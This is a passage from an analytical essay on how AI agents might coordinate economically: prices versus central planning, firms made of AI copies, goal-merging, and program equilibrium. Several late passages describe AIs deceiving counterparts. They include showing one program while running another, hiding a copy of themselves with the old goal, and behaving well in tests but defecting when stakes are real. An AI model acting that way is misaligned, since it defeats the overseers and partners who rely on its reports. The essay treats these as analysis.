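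This method builds on Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), which examined Lerner's suggestion that a state agency could keep allocation efficient where competition was weak. Lerner had not explained how the agency would do this. The method works easily here because neither factory owns the steel and a third party can collect the payments. When one agent already owns what another wants, private information can prevent a deal that would help both.

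Steel is also an easy case because every tonne is alike. An AI that needs chips, electricity and cooling may have no use for any one of them alone, so what it would pay for the chips depends on whether it also gets the other two. Nisan and Segal show that if agents can value bundles in any way, an efficient procedure must reveal a price for every bundle. That takes 7 prices for 3 different items, and more than a billion for 30.

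Accepting less than full efficiency may not reduce the communication needed by much. With two bidders, selling all the items as one lot to the higher bidder always achieves at least half of the greatest possible value. Nisan and Segal prove that with 40 items, any procedure that guarantees more than half must sometimes use about 16 gigabytes of messages, which would take a typist 164 years to type.

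Instead of typing those messages, AIs could send them over a one-gigabit-per-second link in a little over two minutes. But by the same formula, 80 items would take more than three million years, and a link a thousand times faster would still need more than three thousand years. These are worst cases, and many goods are much easier to handle. If the items are good enough substitutes for one another, one price per item is enough, and agents can find those prices with a manageable number of messages.

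A single price per tonne can also fail when production needs a minimum amount of an input. Suppose there are now three tonnes of steel, and each factory has a furnace that needs exactly two. Running it is worth 10 to the tractor factory and 9 to the bridge factory, and a third tonne adds nothing. At any positive price below 4.5 a tonne, both factories want two tonnes, for a total of four. At any price above 4.5, they want two tonnes at most between them. The seller therefore can't sell exactly three tonnes at any single price per tonne. The seller could instead charge 9.5 for two tonnes and give the third away, and the tractor factory would buy the pair. Supporting prices still exist, as Nisan and Segal's theorem requires, but the seller needs a separate price for each quantity.

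Such cases are common, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi notes in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay on Soviet planning. A regular flight has a minimum cost however few people are on board, and someone has to pay to write a program before anyone can copy it. AI models are an extreme case, since training one costs a great deal and copying it costs very little. Shalizi warns that markets in such goods tend towards monopoly, and a monopolist can set its own price, which violates the first assumption of the welfare theorem.

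### How hard plans and prices are to compute

Even if everyone sends honest messages, somebody must still work out the plan. Shalizi treats this as a linear programming problem in which the planner chooses how much of each good to make, given the available resources and techniques, to maximise a weighted sum of the outputs. The planner needs the weights from the start, and they are already much like prices. With the best general methods Shalizi knew of, the number of steps grew roughly as *n*^3.5, where *n* is the number of quantities to choose. A problem a thousand times larger therefore takes about 30 billion times as long.

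According to the economist Alec Nove, the Soviet Union had 12 million different products in 1983. A plan also has to specify where each product is, because a coat in Smolensk is of no use to a buyer in Moscow. Shalizi assumed only a thousand places, which gives 12 billion quantities to plan. He generously supposed that a computer could solve a problem with 12 million quantities in one second. On that assumption, computing the full plan would take about a thousand years.

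His figures are from 2012, and computers and algorithms have improved since. In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), he wrote that planning works if the planners have good data, a clear objective and a problem of limited size, and that more computing power makes larger problems manageable. But an economy of AIs might have far more products than the Soviet Union had, so the planning problem could still be too large even for faster computers.

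Lange's planning board would still face the problem if it set only prices. As far as anyone knew when Shalizi wrote, computing the best prices took as much work as computing the best plan.

A market has to find its prices too, and in general this is hard. Computer scientists describe the difficulty using a class of problems called PPAD, in which a solution always exists but may take extremely long to find. Imagine a huge building where each room has at most one one-way door in and one one-way door out, and you start in a room that has only a door out. If you keep walking, you will eventually reach a room with no way out, because the building is finite and you can never enter the same room twice. But you might have to walk through more rooms than any computer could count. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody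 has found such a method, and most experts doubt that one exists.

Finding competitive equilibrium prices is PPAD-hard even for some simple preferences, such as those of buyers who need goods in fixed proportions. This counts against markets as well as planners. A computer could simulate traders making and revising offers, so if no computer can find the equilibrium quickly, traders can't be relied on to find it quickly either. Real markets may therefore spend much of their time away from equilibrium, where the welfare theorem doesn't apply.

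If there are no increasing returns, a planner with a fixed objective has an easier task than a market in one way. It only has to find the plan that scores highest, whereas equilibrium prices must also leave every trader able to pay for what it buys. But AIs with different goals would first have to agree on the planner's objective. With increasing returns, the planner loses this advantage, because no general method can find the best plan in a reasonable time.

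The computing argument for decentralised exchange is stronger if trades don't all have to use a single set of prices. Shalizi reports that Rob Axtell showed that agents trading in pairs can get close to an equilibrium in a time that grows roughly as *n*². When *n* grows a thousandfold, the work grows about a millionfold instead of 30 billionfold. But the outcome depends on the order in which agents trade, so one AI could end up richer than another by luck.

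### What carries over to AIs

AIs could easily share some of the knowledge that Hayek thought people could never pass on. An engineer who can hear that a pump is about to fail may be unable to explain how, and a colleague may need years to learn the skill. An AI with the same skill could copy its memories, or the numerical weights of its neural network, to another machine. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, which builds on this idea, predicts larger firms and more central control.

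Even if AIs can copy information to each other, those in different places will have different information, because copying takes time. Suppose an AI at a distant site has a terabyte of new data and a connection of ten gigabits per second. Sending everything takes over 13 minutes, and by then conditions at the site have changed. That delay hardly matters for deciding where to dig a mine, but it is far too long for balancing an electricity grid, where supply must match demand from second to second. The AI at the site would have to act on its own, and it would need some measure of how scarce power was elsewhere. A price could provide that measure, but so could a number sent by an AI at headquarters, if both AIs worked towards the same goal.

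Copying could also avoid the huge amount of communication about bundles. The worst case for 80 items would take about 10²³ bits because Nisan and Segal allow agents to value bundles in any way. But if a one-terabyte program can compute what an AI would pay for any bundle, the AI can send the program, which takes only about 8 × 10¹² bits. The recipient would still have to search about 10²⁴ ways of dividing the items between two agents.

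An AI would only want to send such a program to someone it trusted, because the recipient could run it to learn the highest price the AI would accept and then charge that price. The sender could also alter the program before sending it, just as the bridge factory could misstate its need for steel. Copies with the same goal have no reason to do either. Prices have an advantage for AIs with conflicting goals, because each AI can respond to a price without revealing how much more it would have paid.

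## The view that a single plan or a few huge AI firms will replace markets

Much of a modern economy already runs without prices. Workers usually move between departments of a company because a manager told them to, not because the departments bid for them. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why this kind of planning exists inside market economies if prices coordinate production as well as economists say.

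He answered that buying on a market has transaction costs. One long contract would avoid some of them, but the buyer may not know exactly what it will need. It can instead hire people who agree to follow its instructions within certain limits, and settle the details later.

Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. As a firm grows, each additional task tends to cost more to manage, and managers make more mistakes about where people and machines would be most useful. A firm therefore expands until managing one more task costs as much as buying the result on the market or leaving the task to another firm.

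As an invented example, suppose a firm spends $10 on searching and bargaining for each task it buys from outside. Managing tasks inside the firm costs 10 cents for the first, 20 cents for the second and so on, so the firm stops adding tasks at the hundredth, which costs $10. If AI halves the cost of managing, the firm grows to 200 tasks. But if AI also cuts the cost of buying to $2.50, the firm shrinks to 50. Coase noticed the same thing about the telephone. Cheap calls make it easier to manage a distant branch and to deal with a distant supplier, so whether firms grow or shrink depends on which cost falls further.

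### The argument from copies

Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, gave a reason to think that AI will lower the cost of managing by far more. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work people can.) Large firms can spread their fixed costs over more customers, but their employees have their own aims. They hide bad news, compete for promotion and work less hard when nobody is watching. Dai holds that the costs of this behavior grow faster than the number of people involved, and that this is why companies stop growing at a certain size.

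A firm staffed by AIs that all wanted what its chief executive wanted would have almost none of these costs. A worker would report its own mistakes, since hiding them would serve no purpose it cared about. In the example above, the cost of managing a task would stop rising with the number of tasks. If that cost began below the cost of buying, the firm would never have a reason to stop growing. Dai considered only output and saw no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't control the entire economy. The AI wouldn't need precisely defined goals, as long as every copy tried to do what the same person wanted.

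Dai also expects gains when monopolies in different industries merge. For example, one firm might make all batteries, at a cost of 2 each, and another all electric cars, which need one battery and nothing else. At a price of *P*, customers buy 10 − *P* cars. The battery maker makes the most profit by charging 6, and the car maker then makes the most by charging 8. Together they earn 12 from selling 2 cars. A merged firm would count each battery at its true cost of 2, so it would charge 6 for a car, sell 4 and earn 16. Customers would also gain from the lower price. But the two firms could get the same result without merging if the battery maker sold batteries at cost and charged the car maker a fixed fee of, say, 10, and AIs that can bargain easily could agree to such a contract.

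In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central copy would keep sending out specialised versions of itself and absorbing what they learned. Patel was 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

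A later essay, *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, goes further and questions whether AIs would remain separate enough to need trade. It argues that people use prices and contracts because they can't read one another's minds, but an AI that has mastered protein folding could pass on the skill by copying the relevant weights of its neural network.

Readers of the essay doubted that this would be so easy. If copies learn on the job by changing their weights, those changes may become incompatible, so one copy's skill may not work in another. The essay's author replied that most people become competent at a job within three years, so the knowledge specific to a job is probably small enough to summarise and pass on. That seems a fair reason to expect AIs to share skills far more easily than people do, though sharing would still take some work.

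The essay also infers too quickly that AIs with the same knowledge will have the same goals. One company could tell its copy of a model to sell steel for as much as possible, while another company tells an identical copy to buy it for as little as possible. The copies would still have to bargain, despite having the same skills. Dai's version avoids this problem because all the copies in it serve one person.

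### Ownership when contracts have gaps

Firms made of copies are an extreme case. For parties whose interests differ, economists have a theory of when one of them should own everything. No contract covers everything that might happen, so the owner of an asset decides what to do with it in situations not covered by the contract. Economists call this power *residual control*, and Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore used it between 1986 and 1990 to explain who should own what.

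The manager of a café in a chain could spend her evenings learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can describe that effort well enough to pay her for it. Her reward comes later, when she and the chain bargain over the profits, and her share depends on what she could earn without the chain. She therefore has less reason to make the effort if the chain owns the café and its ovens than if she owns them and could carry on alone.

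Brynjolfsson and Hitzig apply this theory to AI. Their basic model has two local managers, a headquarters, and two assets, say two cafés. First the parties choose who owns the cafés, then each decides how much effort to put in, and finally they divide the proceeds. Under central ownership headquarters owns both cafés, and under local ownership each manager owns one. The managers can do business with each other only through headquarters.

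The technology has two parameters. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times as much a party's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of only one. The local autonomy parameter, α, is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of the value of her extra effort that a manager could still produce without headquarters, using only her own café.

The parties divide the proceeds by a rule called the Shapley value. Each party's share is the average amount it would add to the group already there, taken over every order in which the parties could arrive. A manager arrives before headquarters in half of these orders, and she then adds only what she can produce alone. She arrives after headquarters but before the other manager in one sixth of them, and last in the remaining third.

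Suppose an extra hour of her effort is worth $60 when she works with headquarters on her café alone, and α is 0.2. If she owns the café, she gets a sixth of $60, or $10, from arriving when only headquarters is there, and half of 0.2 × $60, or $6, from arriving before headquarters. These add up to $16. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can produce nothing alone, but her hour is worth λ × $60 when she joins headquarters, and a sixth of that is λ × $10. She gets the same amount from arriving last in both cases, so her reward for effort is larger under central ownership when λ is above 1.6.

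In general the condition is

λ > 1 + 3α.

Each party receives only part of what its effort produces, so all of them work less than is best for the group, and stronger rewards make the group richer. Owning the cafés never weakens headquarters' incentive to invest. Central ownership is therefore more efficient whenever the condition holds, and it may also be more efficient below the threshold if headquarters' contribution matters a great deal. Any gain from coordination is enough if managers can do nothing alone (α = 0), but joint direction must make effort more than four times as valuable if they can do everything alone (α = 1).

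### Knowledge that stays where it is

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent Hayek's argument in their model as an asset that can't be transferred. Each café is now useless without its manager's knowledge of local customers, which only she can have. If headquarters owns both cafés but is joined by only the first manager, the second café produces nothing. Coordination therefore requires everyone to take part, and when everyone does, it is possible under either form of ownership. The first manager's reward under central ownership stays at $10 however large λ is, while under local ownership it is still $16. Their second result is that local ownership is always better when knowledge can't be transferred.

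They expect AI to change that premise. Software already turns paper archives into searchable records, learns what skilled workers do from recordings of their work, and finds patterns in data that no person could have noticed. Hayek's shopkeeper knew about half-empty transport and surplus stock nearby, but Walmart's analysts in Bentonville, Arkansas, may now know more about both than any shopkeeper. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

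The same technology can also move knowledge outwards, from headquarters to local owners. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that if headquarters' knowledge became transferable, local owners might be able to do what only a large company can do today, though they still expect the centre to win where coordination matters most. Much also depends on who controls the knowledge. A chain can record its employees and train a model on the recordings, but an AI that owned itself and earned its living from its knowledge would have good reason to refuse to let anyone copy it.

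Headquarters must also be able to use all this knowledge. In a third result, headquarters can process information about only *K* of *N* sites at a time, and central ownership is better if λ is greater than (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). With 100 sites and α at 0.2, the threshold is about 2.4 when headquarters can handle half of the sites and 1.2 when it can handle all of them. More powerful AI raises *K*, which lowers the threshold and so favours central ownership.

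The exact thresholds are less reliable than the direction of the result. The formula treats every incomplete group under local ownership as if headquarters were working with a single manager. But if two of three independent owners work with headquarters, it can already coordinate their two sites. Counting that gain raises the threshold for three sites from 1.4 to 2.2, with α at 0.2 and unlimited processing. Local owners who cooperate through a common hub can get many of the benefits of coordination while keeping their property.

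The model doesn't apply to copies that share one goal. It assumes managers work harder when they keep more of the proceeds, but a copy that wants what headquarters wants would work just as hard if it owned nothing. Local ownership therefore loses its advantage for such copies, even when their knowledge can't move. The advantage remains for AIs with different goals, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think contracts between machines will have gaps too, partly because machines will create situations that nobody foresaw.

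### What has happened so far

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation in American retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Single-shop retailers accounted for about half of retail sales and employment in 1977 and about a third in 2007. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research finding that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, more in sales than in staff.

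This evidence shows that computers can move decisions to the centre, but it is weak evidence that markets will end. Most of it predates modern AI, and cheaper transport and mergers also help to explain why shops disappeared. Walmart still buys its goods from suppliers, and in 1991 it opened a system that shared live sales data with them. This is the sort of change Coase had in mind when he said the telephone could make buying easier as well as managing. Even if four companies did all of America's retailing, they would still compete with one another for customers, staff and goods.

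Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces against centralization. Machines may handle rare cases badly because they have little data on them. Laws on competition and privacy can stop firms from merging or pooling their data, and people may want a human judge or therapist even if an AI would do the job better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these forces to weaken as AI improves. They are less sure about the transition, when quick local reactions may be especially valuable.

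### Whether copies would coordinate well

Hanson doubts that shared values help coordination as much as Dai supposes, and has said that agents with identical values can still coordinate quite badly. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, distinguished the problems caused by conflicting incentives from the other problems of coordination. In the large companies where he had worked, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complicated for him to understand easily, not that his own aims conflicted with it. Explaining such a plan to every worker might take a great deal of effort even if all of them were loyal.

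*Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* gives an example of the second kind of cost. People who make doilies know that some customers want them, but they have to find those customers. The search would take just as long if makers and customers had only goodwill toward each other.

Some evidence suggests that copies have this kind of trouble. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies from 2025 in which teams of language-model agents often did no better than one capable agent working alone, and sometimes did worse. They take this as a sign that AI favours centralisation. But the agents on such a team work on the same task for the same user, so their failures also suggest that a shared goal is not enough for good teamwork. Better models may well work together better, and a firm of copies would need them to, because one agent can't run every mine and power station.

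In his reply to Shah, Dai concludes that complicated plans wouldn't stop one AI from running everything, because its divisions could work as independently as companies do now. He borrows the idea from Hanson's blog post *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, which compares a dozen separate firms with a dozen divisions of one large firm. The divisions keep separate accounts, and their managers have the same incentives they would have in separate firms. The chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating the divisions but otherwise leaves them alone. In theory, the large firm can do everything the separate firms could, and sometimes a little more.

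Hanson was asking why real firms don't behave this way, since profit data suggest that the largest firms are usually too big. In a 1999 email, he had already listed possible reasons merged companies do worse. One board has to oversee what two boards oversaw before. Analysts and speculators learn less about each part. Division managers are hard to reward with anything like shares in their own division, and chief executives meddle to prove their worth.

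AI copies would remove the last two problems, because they wouldn't need shares to motivate them or want credit for being busy. They would help much less with the first two, which concern outsiders, so a firm of copies could have no internal conflict and still serve its owners badly. Patel expects the conflict between shareholders and management to worsen, since the AIs running a firm would know everything about it while shareholders would know about as little as they do now.

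### A firm with no outside

A company today can compare its internal costs with market prices. If its own workshop charges more for repairs than an outside garage, the company can close the workshop. Once the company owns every garage, it has no outside price to compare with.

Patel, drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, doubts that one enormous firm will take over, mainly because planners inside a firm need an outside measure of whether they are succeeding. Profits and losses provide that measure. Planning inside a firm can be faster and cheaper than trading, but a firm that grows too large risks optimising for its own internal figures even as they become less accurate.

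A planner could still calculate prices for its own use, as Lange's planning board would have done, but nobody would profit from correcting its mistakes. Suppose an AI that owns everything values copper at 10 when its best unused purpose would make it worth 20. Every division that uses copper will look more successful than it is. In a market, an outsider who noticed the better use would pay 15 for the copper and grow rich, but inside the single firm, somebody would have to persuade the planner. Shah raised a similar worry that one of Dai's divisions could be wasteful if it had no competitor, and that the firm would have nothing to replace it with. Dai answered that the firm could close any division whose losses outweighed its benefits to the rest of the firm, though he admitted that those benefits might be hard to judge.

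An AI could use an outside measure other than profit. If it wanted paperclips, for example, it could count them. But it could learn little from the total about which of a million decisions had been wrong, and it could not see how many paperclips a rival would have made with the same wire.

Copies are also poor at catching one another's errors. If three independent reviewers each miss one mistake in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three, but if they are copies with the same blind spot, they miss the same mistakes and one in ten gets through. The firm could train different models to check each other, or let rival departments compete for computing power, as Patel suggests. But models with different training may develop different goals, and the firm would then have to monitor and reward them as companies do with people.

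### Distance, and more than one giant

Coase thought a firm becomes harder to manage as its activities spread over a larger area. AI firms would still face some of this difficulty, because communication delays would sometimes force an AI at a distant site to act on its own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Mars, where a message from Earth takes at least three minutes to arrive.

A machine can make its own decisions without owning anything, however. A copy on Mars could run a mine for decades as a branch manager, provided its goals stayed the same. Distance would make property necessary again only if the copy's goals changed as it learned and headquarters could no longer correct them, because the two would then have something to bargain over.

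Even if a single AI owner were the most efficient arrangement, many separate owners would first have to give up or lose their property. Dai thinks that some governments will see the advantage, nationalise their countries' productive resources and put one AI in charge. He expects these countries to outcompete those that refuse. Shah asked what would force the others to follow, since inefficient countries don't disappear as bankrupt firms do. Dai replied that the less centralised countries would lose relative power and have less and less say over the future. His argument is strongest where countries are close to war. But under such an arrangement, everyone else would keep their property only as long as the person whom the AI obeys wanted them to.

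Competition could also leave only a handful of giant firms. Each might be a planned economy of AI copies, but their owners would want different things, and the firms would still have to trade or fight.

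## The view that AIs will merge their goals or bind themselves by code

A few giant AI firms with different goals might merge rather than trade or fight. Wei Dai, who argued that copies of one AI could run a whole economy, also proposed that AIs with different goals could become one agent. Two AIs might both adopt the same compromise goal, each checking that the other had really changed. Or they might jointly build a successor with the compromise goal and give it everything they control. They would then have nothing to dispute and no use for property rights between them. Dai concludes that Hanson's hope of one law protecting everybody would probably fail, because AIs that can merge do not need law among themselves.

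Yudkowsky and Soares consider similar methods in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. AIs might fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition. If they stay separate and their minds are too hard to inspect, they could redesign themselves to be easier to check. Two AIs could also jointly oversee the construction of a third that both trust to represent them. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this may be a lot of trouble but think it could be well worth it, because AIs that can guarantee their promises can make many deals that would otherwise be too risky.

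Royal families did something a little like this when they arranged marriages so that one heir would inherit the claims of both houses and nobody would fight over them. In Dai's scheme, though, the AIs hand over their resources at once instead of at death, and they choose their successor's goal, which royal parents couldn't do.

Merging might be difficult for AIs under human control. Dai doesn't see how an AI that people can shut down or give new goals could merge with one that nobody controls in that way. He considers this a problem for AI safety because controllable AIs might lose out to rivals that can merge.

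### What merging would save

Suppose two AIs hold 50 units of resources each and spend 10% of them on guarding against each other. Each has 45 units left for its own purposes. If they can trade freely, they will already have moved each resource to its best use, so merging would gain them only the 10 units they spend on guarding. A merged successor that split those units equally between the two goals could spend 50 units on each instead of 45.

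Merging generally works better than a market only where the market is inefficient, which happens when the AIs must guard their property, haggle, or pass up good deals because they lack information they can trust.

The saving could also be smaller than 10. If 6 of those units protect the two AIs from a third, the merged agent will still need them, and merging saves only 4. If the two AIs instead spend 3 units on a shared guard that enforces the boundary between them, merging saves only those 3. The AIs must weigh the yearly saving against the one-time expense of checking each other and building the successor. If the merger uses 50 units, they recover them in five years at a saving of 10 units a year, but need almost 17 years at a saving of 3.

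### How to weight two goals

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a compromise goal must be a weighted sum of the goals it combines, if three conditions hold. For two AIs that merge, the first condition is that both AIs and the merged agent judge a risky prospect by its expected utility, which means multiplying the value they put on each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results. The second is that all three agree on the probabilities. The third is that the merged agent prefers whatever both AIs prefer, and is indifferent where both are indifferent.

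Maximizing a weighted sum of two AIs' goals can produce lopsided results. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and the merged agent values a paperclip and a staple equally. If a staple takes even 1% less wire than a paperclip, the agent will turn all its wire into staples.

Both AIs might still accept this in advance. Suppose they have 100 units of wire, and each unit makes one paperclip or one staple. Research will soon double the output of one product, with equal odds for each. If each AI keeps half the wire, it will make either 100 or 50 of its product, an average of 75. A merged agent would make 200 of whichever product the research had improved, so each AI would get either 200 or nothing, an average of 100. Two AIs that care only about the average should merge. But after the discovery the loser would want its wire back, so the merger works only if neither AI can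 undo it.

The theorem assumes that the AIs agree on the probabilities, but they may not. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, showed in 2017 that when they disagree, an efficient compromise shifts weight over time towards whichever AI predicts events better. Each AI's weight is multiplied by the probability it had given to what happened.

For example, suppose two AIs with equal weights are about to survey a site for lithium. The first thinks there is an 80% chance of finding it, and the second thinks 40%. If they find lithium, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.8 to 0.4, so the first AI's goal gets two thirds of the weight. If they don't, it becomes 0.2 to 0.6, and the second AI's goal gets three quarters. By its own beliefs, the first AI expects an average weight of 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/4, or about 58%. The second expects 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 3/4, which is also about 58%. Each expects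 to end up with more than half, so both agree to the arrangement.

In effect, the two AIs have bet their influence over the merged agent. If ten such surveys all found lithium, the first AI's goal would have 1,024 times the weight of the second's. Merging would end the conflict between them but could still leave one AI with almost no influence, just as a market can ruin a bad investor.

### Why rational agents fight

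Merging is most valuable when the alternative is war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. Dai gives an example of such a war. Country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, both countries know this, and fighting would cost each $1 trillion. If B's territory is worth $20 trillion to either side, then in trillions A can expect 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 from war, and B can expect 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1. Both would prefer to war any settlement that left B with between $1 trillion and $3 trillion.

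Fearon explains war mainly by two familiar obstacles to bargaining, private information and the inability to commit. Suppose B has a secret weapon that lowers A's chance of winning to 0.6. B can expect 7 from fighting, but A doesn't know about the weapon and will offer at most 3. Announcing the weapon wouldn't convince A, because a country without one would make the same announcement, and demonstrating it might show A how to defend against it. So they fight, even though both would have done better with a settlement that gave B 8. AIs might avoid this war by jointly building an inspector that looks at both arsenals and reports only each side's odds of winning.

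The commitment problem remains even when both sides know the odds. In Dai's example, the two countries could save $1 trillion each by rolling a ten-sided die instead of fighting, with A taking over B on nine of the ten faces. But if A loses the roll and nothing binds it to the result, it can still expect 17 from attacking and nothing from keeping its word. B's total chance of losing its territory would then be 0.99, and the roll would be worth only 0.1 to B on average, compared with 1 from fighting at once. B therefore refuses to roll. B might offer to surrender in return for 2, but A could take the 2 back once it was in control.

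Dai thinks enforcing deals is usually harder than agreeing on them. If the two countries were AIs, they could hand their armies to a successor whose goal gave A's aims most of the weight, and no separate A would remain to break the deal. But during the handover, whichever AI disarmed last could change its mind, so they might have to disarm in many steps, each too small to be worth cheating on.

### Promises that other programs can read

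AIs may not have to merge to make binding promises, if each can read the program that will act for the other. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004 under the name *program equilibrium*. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain it with a prisoner's dilemma. To cooperate here might mean leaving the other AI's machines alone, and to defect might mean seizing them. The row player's payoff comes first:

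| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **One cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **One defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Two players who simply choose an action will both defect and get 0, because defecting always earns one point more.

Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. One possible program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, its opponent will defect, so it can get at most 0. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once and have no court to enforce an agreement.

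Checking for copies is fragile, because a single extra space in the code makes two programs defect against each other, so the players would have to agree on the exact text beforehand. Researchers have therefore designed programs that search for a proof of what the other program will do. The main example in Duclaux and colleagues' paper defects unless it finds a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It can cooperate with programs whose code looks nothing like its own. As long as its logic never proves anything false, other programs can't exploit it, because it cooperates only with those that cooperate with it.

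Two of these programs will cooperate with each other if they search far enough for a proof, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955. If a short enough proof existed that both programs cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate. So the logical system can prove, from the code alone, that *if* there is such a proof, *then* both cooperate. Löb showed that a system able to prove a statement of this form can also prove its conclusion, so a proof that both programs cooperate does exist.

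Small changes to the rule can greatly change the outcome. Duclaux and colleagues paired this cautious program with a friendlier one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code turns each program into the other, so by symmetry the two must take opposite actions. The cautious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. An AI that adopted the friendlier rule to encourage peace would lose its machines to a program designed only to protect itself. For some other pairs of programs, the outcome is unknown because it depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be.

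### Choosing among many stable deals

Readable programs can make a deal binding, but they don't determine which deal the AIs will make. In the game above, the first player's program could toss a coin to decide whether to cooperate, while the second player's program always cooperates. Each program would defect if the other player used anything but the agreed program. The first player averages 2.5 and the second 0.5. This is also an equilibrium, since a player that switched to another program would get at most 0.

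*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) states the general result that programs able to read each other can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure by itself. Mutual defection also remains stable. *CoopEval* (2026), a test of how language-model agents cooperate, lets them use contracts or a mediator whose full plan they know in advance. It treats finding a good contract or mediator as the critical task and asks each agent to propose one.

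Competition might favour the better deals. With a set of eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues found some equilibria in which both players always cooperate, some in which both always defect, and one in which both cooperate with probability 11/18. They then simulated populations in which programs that score higher become more common. Every randomly chosen starting population ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5% of those with a set of ten programs. But the prisoner's dilemma has one obvious fair outcome, and there may be no such outcome between two AIs with different goals and unequal power.

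How they divide the gains will depend on what each would get without a deal. In John Nash's standard model of bargaining, two AIs that value resources in the same way split the gain from agreement equally. In the earlier example, the two AIs have 50 units each. If talks fail and each goes back to guarding its own property, each has 45 units to use. Merging gains them 10 in total, so each goal gets 50. Suppose instead that failure would lead to a war over all 100 units. One AI would win with probability 0.9, and each side would lose 10 units in the fighting. The stronger AI could then expect 80 units and the weaker one 0. Merging gains them 20 in total, and splitting that equally gives the stronger AI 90 and the weaker one 10.

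Bargaining theory doesn't determine the right fallback if talks fail. In his 2022 series of posts "Boundaries", Critch suggested that the boundaries between agents, such as a cell's membrane or a country's border, could define it, with each agent keeping to its own side. Property lines might therefore return as the starting point for bargaining, even among AIs that planned to eliminate them by merging.

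AIs would have a good reason to want property as the fallback if talks fail. In the war example, the stronger AI's share of the merged agent is 100 units times its chance of winning. Raising that chance from 0.9 to 0.95 would gain it 5 units, so it would be willing to spend up to 5 units on weapons before the talks, and the weaker AI would spend resources to stop it. If the fallback is property, weapons don't affect the deal and nobody needs to buy them. However, an AI that could get 90 units by threatening war has little reason to accept a fallback that gets it only 50. Property can be the fallback only if AIs would still respect it after talks had failed. The merging view may therefore depend on the stability that Assadi expects property to have.

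Commitments can also clash if AIs make them too early. Suppose one of two equally strong AIs binds itself, before talks begin, to accept no less than 54 of the 100 units. If the other AI has made no commitment, its best response is to take the remaining 46, because it would get only 45 if they stayed separate. Each AI therefore gains by committing first, perhaps before it knows much about the other. If both do it, they demand 108 units in total and neither can back down, so they stay separate, or go to war if that is the fallback. An AI could avoid the clash by reading the other's program and giving way to any demand it found there, but others would soon learn to demand more from it.

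### Whether AIs can trust what they read

These methods all require AIs to understand and believe what they read. Assadi thinks neural networks are too opaque for this, and isn't sure that sharing weights would give AIs an advantage over humans, since brain scans are possible too. Lin and colleagues explain that a network's behavior depends on millions of weights with no obvious structure, and that quite different sets of weights can produce the same behavior. Feeding one network's weights into another therefore takes a lot of computation, and the second network would have trouble interpreting them.

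Dai thinks two AIs could merge without writing their goals down. They might isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes, then build a successor that maximises a weighted average of the two ratings. But if one network rates outcomes from 0 to 10 and the other from 0 to 1,000, a simple average would mostly follow the second. To set fair weights, the AIs would still have to understand what the numbers mean.

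In some networks, the goals may be too entangled with everything else to isolate. Dai expects AIs with separable goals to outcompete the rest, because they could merge and gain the benefits of coordination. This assumes that an AI can have separable goals without being much less intelligent, and nobody knows whether it can.

AIs could partly avoid the problem by putting a short, readable program in charge of the resources at stake. In similar research by Lin and colleagues, a language model writes each player's strategy as ordinary source code, which another language model can read. But the other side must still verify that the program controls the resources. An AI could show one program and run another. It could also hand over its known resources to a successor while hiding a copy of itself, with its old goal, on another computer.

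Duclaux and colleagues consider a case where each player can change what its program will do without changing what the other player sees. They prove that, unless players choose their programs at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both players defect. Testing a program helps only if the program can't distinguish a test from real use. Otherwise it can cooperate in every test and defect when the resources are real.

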